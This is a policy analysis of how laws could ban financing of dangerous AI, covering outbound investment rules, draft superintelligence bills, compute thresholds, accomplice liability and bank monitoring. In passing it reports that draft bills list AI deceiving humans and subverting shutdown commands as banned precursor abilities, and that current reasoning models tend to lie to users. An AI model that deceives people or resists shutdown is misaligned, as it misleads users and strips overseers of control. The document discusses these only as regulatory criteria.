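Suppose that in March 2025 a Californian venture fund pays $20 million for 10% of a private developer in Shanghai. The developer's largest model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and has no military or surveillance use. The fund can make this investment but must report it within 30 days. A year later, the developer trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

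The fund can keep its shares because the ban depends on what it knew when it bought them, and the developer was below the threshold then. Now that the developer has crossed the threshold, the fund can't buy more private shares in the next funding round. If it had bought a convertible note instead, it couldn't convert the note now, because conversion is a separate transaction. It could still give the developer an ordinary loan.

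The Treasury might also challenge the original purchase. Under the rule, developing a system includes designing it, and an investor can know about something that is highly likely to happen. If the developer had shown the fund detailed plans in 2025 for a model of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Treasury could argue that the investment was prohibited from the start. The fund could reply that the rule covers a system that "is trained" with that much computation, and that no such system existed yet. The rule's text doesn't clearly settle which argument is right.

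Or the fund might discover in 2026 that the developer had secretly trained a model above the limit before selling it the shares. The fund would then have 30 days to tell the Treasury, but the Treasury could still decide that the fund should have known all along.

A law meant to prevent dangerous training would need to treat a developer's growth after the investment differently than Part 850 does. The fund's $20 million could help pay for the training run that crosses the threshold, and the fund would keep its share of the profits. Part 850 does not require the fund to monitor what the developer trains after the deal closes.

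### Penalties and the first case

The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). For a prohibited $20 million investment, the maximum would be $40 million. A venture fund that hoped to make ten times its money might accept that risk, but the Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake, which would take away the gain. The Treasury can refer suspected crimes to the Attorney General. It can exempt a deal that serves the national interest, but only before the deal is complete.

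The first publicly known enforcement action came in 2026, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports. The Treasury fined Amidi, the parent company of the Silicon Valley investor Plug and Play, $200,000 for not reporting an investment by a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled. In April 2025, the fund had put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI and robots.

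The fine was more than twice the investment and about half the maximum. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) points out that the Treasury fined Amidi for not filing the report, and that the investment itself seems to have been legal. The Treasury found the deal through its own market monitoring, which suggests that it can detect even small investments made through foreign subsidiaries. One case doesn't show how many investments it misses, and there is still no publicly known penalty for a prohibited investment.

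### The COINS Act and a proposed ban on nearly all Chinese AI

Congress gave the program its own statute in December 2025, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. It adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the countries covered, and requires the Treasury to look for unreported investments. It also authorizes $150 million a year for two years, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). By comparison, the committee that reviews foreign investment in American businesses had about $45 million in fiscal year 2025.

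On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed regulations under the act. They would drop the compute thresholds and end-use tests for AI and prohibit covered investments in any company from the listed countries that develops an AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the ban would include companies that extend the abilities of someone else's model, for instance by building an agent on top of it, and makers of AI-controlled robots and vehicles. The ban would very probably cover Noematrix, so a stake like Amidi's would be illegal even if the investor reported it.

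The proposal calls all these systems "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 2026 requires agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in certain documents. The term doesn't mean AI that exceeds human ability here, and it could cover a fairly simple warehouse robot.

The Treasury's reason for dropping the thresholds is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". It also argues that military and civilian uses have become harder to separate. Both problems are real, but dropping the thresholds is a very blunt solution. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that has mostly taken a relaxed approach to technology controls.

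Other changes would ease the rule for investors. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists new exceptions for bank lending and underwriting (helping a company sell its shares). Investments below $50,000 would not have to be reported, but could still be prohibited. The exceptions for public securities and certain funds would stay, and the regulations would no longer mention criminal penalties.

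Investors could also ask the Treasury for confidential feedback on whether a deal is prohibited, although its answer wouldn't be binding. The Treasury might publish a database of covered companies, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). Investors would then have an official list to check, which Belgium's cluster munitions law never gave them.

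The deadline for comments was December 7, 2026, and the COINS Act requires final regulations by March 13, 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The thresholds in Part 850 apply until the new regulations take effect.

### Has American investment fallen?

There seems to be no good measurement of how much investment the rule has stopped. Before the rule took effect, the Treasury estimated from 2021–2023 data that it would affect about 106 transactions a year by 60 investors, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rule To Limit Certain Outbound Investments* (2024). U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, which is about 57 a year.

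The estimate and the number of notifications aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that investment fell by almost half. The estimate includes prohibited deals, which investors wouldn't normally report, and the notifications leave out deals like Amidi's that investors should have reported but didn't. The two figures also cover different years. Far more AI companies now train models with over 10²³ operations than did in 2021, so the number of notifiable deals could have risen even if investors had become more cautious.

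Even a well-measured fall in American investment would be hard to attribute to the rule. Some investors probably pulled back after the order of August 2023, more than a year before they had to. Others may have left because of American export controls, Chinese regulation or poor returns. A better test would compare American investors with investors from countries that have no such rule, in the same kinds of Chinese companies, before and after the rule took effect in 2025. If only the Americans left, the rule would be a likely cause. But that wouldn't show that Chinese developers had less money, since investors from elsewhere could have replaced the Americans.

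### Applying such a rule to American developers

Congress would have to pass a new statute to apply this rule to companies such as OpenAI. Part 850 relies on emergency powers over transactions that involve foreign interests, and the COINS Act concerns companies linked to particular countries. The new statute would also need different criteria for choosing which companies to cover. The military test, for example, would penalize anyone who invested in an American company that sells AI to the Pentagon, whether or not its systems were dangerous.

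The compute tests would be easier to reuse domestically, although how well they identify dangerous systems is disputed. The Treasury's new answer to that problem, banning investment in every Chinese AI company, would not be an option domestically. The ban deprives American investors of some opportunities, but extending it to every American AI company would cut off investment in most of the country's AI industry, including companies that make harmless products.

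A domestic rule would also have to cover investors and kinds of financing that Part 850 does not. Part 850 binds Americans, so a domestic version with the same scope would let SoftBank or Singapore's state funds keep buying OpenAI's or Anthropic's shares. Congress could prevent this by forbidding developers to accept the money. The rule would also have to cover ordinary loans and chip leases, or developers could borrow money and lease chips instead of selling shares. If the rule kept the exception for public securities, investors could keep trading Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq, and Congress would have to decide whether they could also buy new shares from the company.

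The knowledge standard could stay much as it is. It might work better for American developers, because American investors can question them more easily than Chinese developers, and courts can enforce their promises. The main addition would be to require investors to check again before each new payment, so that they couldn't rely on year-old information about what a developer was training.

Google and Meta would be harder to restrict through investment rules because they can pay for training from their own earnings. Part 850 offers a partial precedent by covering an American company that uses its own money to set up an AI business in China. A domestic version of that provision would stop Google from spending its own money on a prohibited training run, which is almost the same as banning the run.

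## Defining the AI that may not be financed, and the help that counts

A ban on funding dangerous AI has to define which AI it covers and what counts as funding it. Legislators could borrow from four detailed drafts: two bills and two international agreements. All four are aimed mainly at developers, so they would need changes before a bank could use them to decide which loans to refuse.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and clear rules, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils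 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The British bill is unlikely to pass either. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government won't support the bill but is exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

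Both international drafts would limit how much computation developers may use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty open to all countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI.

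### Defining AI by what it could do

The most direct definitions describe the outcome legislators want to prevent. The American bill bans AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A developer can't get around either definition by using fewer chips or inventing a new training method.

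But these definitions would give a lender little guidance. When the lender signs, the model doesn't exist yet, and the developer can only guess what it will be able to do. Small changes of wording could also decide whether a loan was legal. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on September 3, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range" of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as a human, so a prosecutor could have argued that the September 3 definition already covered Astra. The sponsors had dropped "match" from the definition by the time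 they introduced the bill.

A more basic objection is that proof would come too late. To convict someone of building superintelligence, a prosecutor would have to show that the finished system met the definition. The clearest evidence that it could disempower humanity would be that it had done so, and the ban would already have failed once the system was built.

The British draft avoids part of this problem by punishing people before they succeed. It would criminalize intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" superintelligence, or taking part in activities with reckless disregard for the risk that they will lead to it. A company that announced it was building superintelligence could be guilty before it had finished training anything, and a bank could learn of the company's aim from the announcement. But if the company called its project a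 better assistant, the bank would have to judge the risk from the company's research.

### Dangerous abilities that appear earlier

Legislators could instead ban AI with abilities that suggest it is approaching superintelligence. The British draft requires the government to list at least four: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. An ability counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. The American bill would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

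Experts can test for such abilities in existing models, so a lender could ask for the results. But those results wouldn't cover the developer's next model, which the loan would pay for. A broad definition might also ban products already on sale. Scher and colleagues note that current models, especially those trained to reason step by step, tend to lie to their users despite their developers' efforts. If that counts as deceiving humans, almost any loan to a frontier developer could be illegal.

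Financiers also need to know whether the law bans a model with a dangerous ability or lets the developer remove the ability. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists AI that can subvert shutdown commands among the banned systems. The press release at the bill's introduction lists the same ability as one the new department would help developers remove. A bank could reasonably fund a developer that had agreed to remove the ability, but not one whose model was illegal regardless.

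The British draft gives lenders something more concrete to check, because the government would have to prescribe precautions for developers. These would include filtering the training data and ensuring that training doesn't reward the listed abilities. A bank could compare a developer's plans with the official requirements without having to predict what the model would be able to do. If the developer ignored the requirements and created a related risk of superintelligence, a court would treat the developer as reckless unless evidence showed otherwise. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on somebody knowing which precautions work.

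The same draft bans automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems carry out to a substantial extent without a person approving each major stage. The maximum sentence is life in prison, the same as for building superintelligence. A lender is quite likely to find out about this research, since a developer raising money for it would probably describe it in the business plan. But the definition also includes using AI in this way to design specialized AI hardware, so it could cover a chip maker with no interest in building superintelligence.

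### Compute thresholds and why they go stale

A limit on training compute gives lenders a number they can check. The pause in the American bill covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and the outbound investment rule starts to prohibit investment in most Chinese models at roughly the same level. Miotti sets the limit at 10²⁴, as do Scher and colleagues. A lender can't watch a training run, but it can work out from the number of chips and the planned schedule whether the run would exceed the limit. It can also make the borrower promise to stay below it.

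The effect of a compute threshold depends heavily on which activities it covers. Miotti's treaty would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above that limit but let people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A start-up that only ran DeepSeek-R1 on rented chips would violate Miotti's treaty, so a ban on funding prohibited activities would cover a loan for its server bills. The same loan would be legal under the MIRI draft.

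Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce dangerous AI, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres, which makes the limit easier to enforce. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed and utilization assumed in earlier examples, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. For any larger project, a lender could then start by checking whether inspectors monitor the building.

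Critics of thresholds reply that any fixed number becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation required falls by a factor *r* every year, a threshold *T* has to fall to *T* / *rⁿ* after *n* years to keep covering the same ability. For example, if the requirement falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ should fall to 10²⁵ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, after three years. Scher and colleagues agree that the capability of models trained with a given amount of computation increases "rapidly", but the rate is uncertain and may differ between abilities. The table shows how much the adjusted threshold depends on the rate.

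| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after one year | Limit after three years | Time for 1,000 chips to reach the three-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 289 days |
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 36 days |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 11 days |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²² | 2 days |

If the limit stays at 10²⁵ operations and training efficiency triples each year, then after three years a developer could legally build a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations when the law passed. Lowering the limit to 3.7 × 10²³ would offset those gains but cover far more borrowers. At $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and one of 3.7 × 10²³ costs about $500,000. Many university laboratories and small companies could afford the smaller run, often without a loan, and most of them would be training something harmless.

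Miotti's treaty would have governments review the limit at least once a year, on the assumption that dangerous AI will need less computation over time. A lower limit could make a five-year loan illegal halfway through. The fairest rule would be to judge each payment by the limit in force when the bank makes it. The bank then wouldn't be punished for old payments, but it couldn't keep funding a project that has become illegal.

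Compute limits also miss improvements that developers make without a large training run. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research on algorithms, and Miotti's treaty bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation is used to build them. A financing ban could combine a compute threshold with an outcome definition. A lender would normally have to check only the threshold, but could still be guilty if it knew that a smaller project was meant to produce superintelligence.

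### Named developers and missing licences

None of the four drafts seems to define dangerous AI by listing named developers, though such a list would be the easiest rule for a lender to follow, since the lender would only have to look up the borrower. The ControlAI draft comes closest, with a public register of major suppliers of computing power rather than developers. The government would have to give each supplier its reasons for listing it and review the register at least once a year.

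A list of developers could copy these safeguards, but it would still cover companies rather than projects. A bank couldn't fund a listed developer's medical software, while a new company formed by the same researchers could borrow freely until the government noticed it. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 tried to deal with a similar problem by banning certain guns by make and model, extending the ban to copies, and adding a test based on features. Equally powerful hunting rifles without those features remained legal. A list of developers would also need a general test to catch new ones, and that test would have to measure danger, not just features that are easy to see.

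Banning finance for unlicensed development leaves a regulator to make the technical decision about which AI may be financed. Under the American bill, a company would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI once the pause ended. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. The MIRI draft also requires approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

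For a lender, this would be like asking a builder for planning permission. The lender would check that the developer has the document, without having to judge whether the model is dangerous. But the document has to cover what the loan will pay for. A company's charter wouldn't prove that the regulator had accepted its plans for a particular training run. A licence could also be withdrawn, so the lender would have to check again before each payment.

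Licensing can't replace the other definitions entirely, because the law still has to define who needs a licence. A compute threshold would suit licensing better than an outright ban. If the threshold were a little too low, developers of some harmless projects would have to fill in forms and wait, whereas under a ban they would have to stop. The regulator could also lower the threshold as developers became more efficient, without closing down every small laboratory. All this depends on a regulator that can tell safe projects from dangerous ones reasonably quickly.

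### Which drafts mention money or computing power

The published summaries of the American bill don't mention lenders, investors or cloud companies. They describe a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. Companies that break the rules would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". A prosecutor might use the word "circumvent" against a fund that set up a shell company to hide a banned project, but could not easily apply it to an ordinary loan.

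The main obligations in Miotti's treaty don't mention funding or assistance. The treaty would make governments report where large concentrations of advanced chips are, but it wouldn't make supplying the chips an offence. The MIRI draft focuses on locating and monitoring chips. Its overview of main components includes export controls and economic sanctions, but no rule for banks or investors. Countries that joined either agreement could end up disagreeing about whether it covered investment, as with cluster munitions.

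The British draft goes much further. It would require anyone who supplies computing power to tell the government if they knew or suspected that a customer was using it for an offence under the act. The largest suppliers would also have to keep a register of their customers, recording how much computing power each one used and, if known, what for. Failing to report would lead to a civil penalty.

Banks wouldn't have this duty at first, because computing power is the only resource the draft requires the government to monitor. But the government could add any measurable resource essential to a process contributing to superintelligence, and money seems to qualify. It could do so through regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects. ControlAI may not have had banks in mind, and a court might be reluctant to read the power so broadly, so a legislature that wanted banks to report should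 say so in the act.

The draft's word "facilitate" could already make lending a crime. A bank that knowingly paid for a project to build superintelligence would have little defence. If it only suspected something, its liability would depend on whether it had been reckless, judged by what a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done. A small lender could reasonably miss warning signs that a large bank with its own AI experts should notice. The court would also presume a substantial risk if the bank's activities were "materially connected with" a significant improvement in one of the listed abilities. A prosecutor could argue that paying for the chips is such a connection.

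Bank employees could face more legal risk than the bank. Under the draft, an individual who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence counts as having committed it too. To use the defence, a loan officer would have to show that they didn't intend to contribute, couldn't reasonably have known that they might be contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A loan officer who chose not to ask questions would fail on the last two points. The Swiss law on cluster munitions is almost the opposite, because it lets a banker approve a loan despite suspecting what it will pay for.

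Foreign investors could also be covered. The draft applies to activities in the United Kingdom, but a person abroad counts as acting there if they direct or materially influence those activities, and a court may consider "funding decisions" and the allocation of computing power. A New York fund that approved the budget for a training run in London could therefore be guilty. The position of a London bank that funded a run in Texas is less clear. If the relevant activity is the training, there is no offence because it takes place abroad, but a prosecutor could argue that the bank facilitated it from London.

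### When ordinary criminal law reaches a funder

Some funders could go to prison even under a ban that mentioned only developers. In the United States, anyone who aids or abets a federal crime can receive the same punishment as the person who committed it. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, a banker who knowingly helped a developer break it might face the same 20 years in prison. The bank could be guilty too, because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

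The prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the banker helped with the crime and intended it to happen. Bankers usually want only the interest, so the dispute would probably be about intent. In a 2014 case about an armed drug deal, the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime, knowing all the relevant facts in advance, has the necessary intent. It expressly left open whether a gun-shop owner has that intent if he sells a gun to a criminal, knowing how it will be used but not caring. A bank that makes a loan on ordinary terms is in much the same position as the shop owner. It would look more like a participant if it designed the loan to hide the training run from regulators, or charged extra because the run was illegal.

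How far accomplice law reaches also depends on how the ban defines the AI. A helper has to know the facts that make the conduct a crime, but usually doesn't have to know that the law forbids it. If the ban covers training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a banker who has read a plan for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ knows the run is over the threshold, even if they have never heard of the ban. If the law instead bans AI that exceeds human ability in most domains, the banker would have to know that the model will exceed it. Nobody could know that before training, so accomplice law would rarely apply to a loan under this definition. Avoiding the facts isn't safe either, because American courts treat a person as knowing something if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out.

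Accomplice law also doesn't cover a financier if nobody commits or attempts the crime. Suppose a bank lends a developer $200 million for a banned training run, and the developer goes bankrupt before buying any chips. The bank has probably not aided a completed crime, and the developer may not have done enough to be guilty of an attempt. In England and Wales, a separate offence created in 2007 covers people who do something capable of assisting a crime, believing that somebody will commit it, whether or not anyone does. They have a defence if they acted reasonably. A financing ban would cover the loan whatever happened to the developer afterwards.

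Legislators could also rule out accomplice liability by accident. If a ban on developers exempted passive lenders, as the ARCH Act does for civil claims, a court would probably conclude that the legislature didn't want those lenders charged as accomplices. An exemption should therefore state that it doesn't protect a lender that knows its money will pay for a prohibited run.

### A data-centre loan with a tenth of the chips in doubt

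Suppose a bank agrees to lend $2 billion over five years to a special-purpose company that is building a data centre with 50,000 chips. A frontier developer will rent the whole building and plans to use 90% of the chips to run existing models for customers, but it hasn't decided what to do with the other 5,000. The bank's technical adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will use them for a banned training run. Those chips account for about $200 million of the loan.

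| What the law bans funding for | What the bank can find out before signing | What it should probably do |
|---|---|---|
| AI that exceeds human ability | The developer's stated aims, but not what the model will be able to do | Lend, unless the developer is openly trying to build such a system |
| AI with dangerous precursor abilities | Tests of the last model and precautions planned for the next | Lend only if there are official precautions and the developer agrees to follow them |
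| Training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more | That 5,000 chips could reach the limit in 58 days | Lend if the developer promises to stay below it and reports its chip use |
| Named developers | Whether the developer is on the list | Refuse the whole $2 billion if it is; otherwise lend |
| Unlicensed training runs | Whether the developer has a licence for this run | Lend $1.8 billion and hold back the rest until it has one |

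The adviser's 30% estimate would lead to different results under different rules on knowledge. It is far too low to make the bank an accomplice or to satisfy the Swiss rule. Under the British draft, a court might find the bank reckless if the possible harm was catastrophic and the bank had not asked for any promises about the 5,000 chips. Under a rule like the one for outbound investment, the bank would face liability if a diligent inquiry would have turned up a written plan for the run.

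A legislature would also have to decide whether one banned run makes the whole loan illegal. It should not exempt runs that use less than a fixed share of the building, such as 10% or 20%, because the danger depends on the size of the run, not the size of the building. A developer with 5,000 chips could train the same model in a small data centre or in one with 500,000 chips, where those 5,000 would be only 1% of the total. A better rule would ban any payment that the bank knows will support a prohibited run, whatever its share of the loan, and leave the rest of the loan unaffected.

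A rule about buildings would be even simpler. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a separate bill, would stop the construction of new data centres, which it defines partly by whether they use more than 20 megawatts of power. A lender always knows how much power a building will have, and one with 50,000 advanced chips would need well over 20 megawatts. But a financing ban on such buildings would also block the $1.8 billion for running existing models, and it wouldn't stop a banned run in a data centre that was already open.

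The bank's position could change after it signs. Suppose it pays the loan in ten instalments of $200 million, and after the fourth the developer reveals that it will use the 5,000 chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the law bans such runs, the bank probably isn't liable for the first four payments, because it didn't know about the run. The fifth is much riskier, even if it pays for cooling equipment that serves the whole building. But if the bank stops paying, the developer might sue for breach of contract, as a cloud customer might if its provider cut it off. The bank should insist on a clause that lets it suspend payments while a regulator decides.

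## Who would monitor financing

A ban on financing dangerous AI works only if somebody notices that a loan is paying for a prohibited training run. Governments already try to keep money away from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and they rely mostly on banks to check names against official lists and report suspicious transactions. Banks could do both for AI, but a specialist regulator would have to tell them which names to look for.

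### How governments control weapons finance

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires countries to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, along with any financing "that would contribute to proliferation". It leaves the details to each country, and the WTO notes that neither the resolution nor its committee requires a particular list of controlled goods.

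The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, tells countries in its Recommendation 7 to freeze the assets of people and companies that the Security Council has named, for example for helping North Korea's weapons programme. Banks comply through name screening, in which software compares the names of customers and of the parties to each payment with the official list, and an employee checks possible matches.

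Banks also file suspicious-activity reports. An American bank sends them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects and analyses them for investigators. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing it. It normally has 30 days to report after spotting the suspicious activity. That is too slow to stop a payment, but it could be fast enough to interrupt a 58-day training run.

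American export rules also forbid anyone to finance a covered item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur (Mondaq, *New BIS guidance recommends that financial institutions implement export control due diligence*, 2024). A bank that financed chips for a data centre it knew was breaking the November 2026 rule on rented chips could therefore break the law itself.

To help banks comply with export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) recommends researching customers before taking them on, reviewing transactions for warning signs and screening some payments in real time. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* (2024) argues that the guidance implies a significant expansion of banks' duties, although the government adopted no new regulation.

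### Why names are easier to check than purposes

Suppose a customer tells its bank to pay $40 million to a company called Northfield Compute for "equipment". The bank can screen the company's name by comparing it with a list before sending the money. It can usually rule out a false match by checking an address or a company number.

To screen for a purpose, the bank would have to find out what Northfield will do with the equipment. The payment message doesn't include this information, and Northfield may not have decided. It could use the same chips to answer patients' questions for a hospital or to train a prohibited model. The bank's employees are unlikely to be AI engineers, and two careful employees might reach different conclusions from the same documents.

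Name screening is easier, but most countries still do it badly. According to FATF (2025), only 16% of the countries assessed were highly or substantially effective at carrying out the UN's financial sanctions on weapons proliferation. The rating covers a country's whole system, so it doesn't measure how often banks miss a listed name. Screening can't catch a listed company that pays through an unlisted one, and FATF names intermediaries and hidden ownership among the main ways to evade sanctions.

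If the law banned loans for unlicensed training runs, banks could check a loan's purpose almost as easily as they check names. An AI regulator would publish a register listing each licence number with the borrower, the site and the permitted amount of computation. A bank would only have to compare the loan documents with the register. A developer could still deceive the bank by obtaining a licence for one run and carrying out another.

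### Following $300 million from a fund to a training run

Suppose an American credit fund lends $300 million to a new special-purpose company in Texas, which will buy 7,500 chips and lease them to a developer. The developer secretly plans to use them for a prohibited training run. Several people could check the money on its way.

1. **The fund, before it signs.** A new borrower triggers this check. The fund's lawyers identify the Texas company and its owners, and they read the lease, so they know who the tenant is. But funds may have weaker legal duties than banks. FATF's 2016 review of the United States found too few obligations on investment advisers, lawyers and accountants, as Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, report.
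2. **The fund's bank, when it sends the money.** A match with a listed name would trigger a closer look. The Texas company is two months old and appears on no list.
3. **The Texas company's bank, when the money arrives.** Activity that doesn't fit the customer's stated business would trigger a review. A data-centre company that receives $300 million and pays most of it to a chip supplier is doing what it said it would do.
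4. **The chip supplier, before delivery.** An export would trigger checks on the buyer and its customers. These chips are staying in Texas.

After that, none of the fund's money moves towards the developer, which instead receives computing power and pays the Texas company monthly rent. The developer's bank sees an AI company paying for a data centre. Only the data centre's operator could notice the training run, from the usage records that compute providers already keep.

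The loan could therefore pass every check even if everyone did their job. If a financing ban used licence numbers, the best time for a new check would be before the fund signs, because its lawyers are already reading the lease and no money has moved. The check could apply to any loan above $10 million for AI chips. The fund's bank could then refuse to send any instalment without a valid number, so a prohibited loan would be paid out only if both the fund and the bank made the same mistake.

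### What each possible monitor can see and do

The table describes the position in the United States. The last row is hypothetical, because no American regulator yet has these powers over AI.

| Monitor | What it sees | What it lacks | What it may do with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank compliance department | Customers, payments and the bank's own loan contracts | How the borrower uses its chips | Refuse the business; report suspected crimes |
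| FinCEN | Reports from banks and other financial businesses | Anything they didn't report; AI expertise | Analyse reports and share them with investigators |
| Bank supervisor | The files of the banks it examines | Loans by private funds | Order a bank to correct unsafe or illegal practices; refer suspected crimes |
| Securities supervisor | Prospectuses, published accounts and fund filings | Details of many private deals | Demand disclosure; sue over false statements |
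| Export-control agency | Licence applications and information on foreign buyers | Most domestic sales and their funding | Refuse licences; penalize violations |
| Auditor | Contracts, invoices and bank balances | Up-to-date information, since most audits are yearly | Report illegal acts to the company's board and, in serious unresolved cases at listed companies, have them brought to the securities supervisor |
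| Insurer | Whatever the applicant discloses, and sometimes the site | Anything the applicant hides | Refuse cover or charge more; it usually has no duty to report |
| AI regulator | Training plans, test results and compute records | Payments, unless others share them | Whatever its statute allows |

Banks see the most payments, but they can't freely give the government their customers' records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reminded them that they may release such records only in limited circumstances (OCC, 2025). Today a bank has nothing to report when it lends for a lawful training run, however dangerous the model might be. If a financing ban made the loan a crime, the bank could file a suspicious-activity report about it.

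Bank supervisors could examine whether banks were checking properly, but in August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). A loan to a rich developer could be very safe for the bank and still pay for a dangerous model. Congress would have to make AI checks part of the examiners' job.

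Auditors would often be too late to stop a training run, because a developer could start and finish a 58-day run between two annual audits. They would be more useful for finding chips that a company had bought but not declared. Insurers can ask questions before a project starts, but only if the developer wants insurance or the law requires the developer to have it.

Of the candidates, only an AI regulator could be expected to judge a training plan. It would make sense for the regulator to decide which runs are allowed and keep the register, while banks check the register and FinCEN collects the banks' reports. Banks would then depend on the regulator to keep the register accurate and answer quickly.

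### How well financial monitoring works

The best-known estimate of how well money-laundering controls work, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

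Pol divided the money recovered by an estimate of all criminal money, and he warns that the data are too poor for his findings to be definitive. The amount recovered is fairly easy to count, but criminal income is hard to measure. If the true total were $1 trillion a year, the same $3 billion would be 0.3%. Other estimates differ a good deal but are also low. Judge and Kashyap cite 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol, and Pol mentioned a range of 0.1% to 3.3% across countries in an interview, ACC Docket's *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*.

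A low share also doesn't prove that the controls fail, because authorities would find little to seize if the controls deterred most criminals from using banks. Officials also disagree about what the controls are for. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, found that European policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors gave a range of goals besides reducing money laundering. A ban on financing AI would have a clearer aim, so its results should be judged by how many prohibited runs it prevented, not by how much money the government seized.

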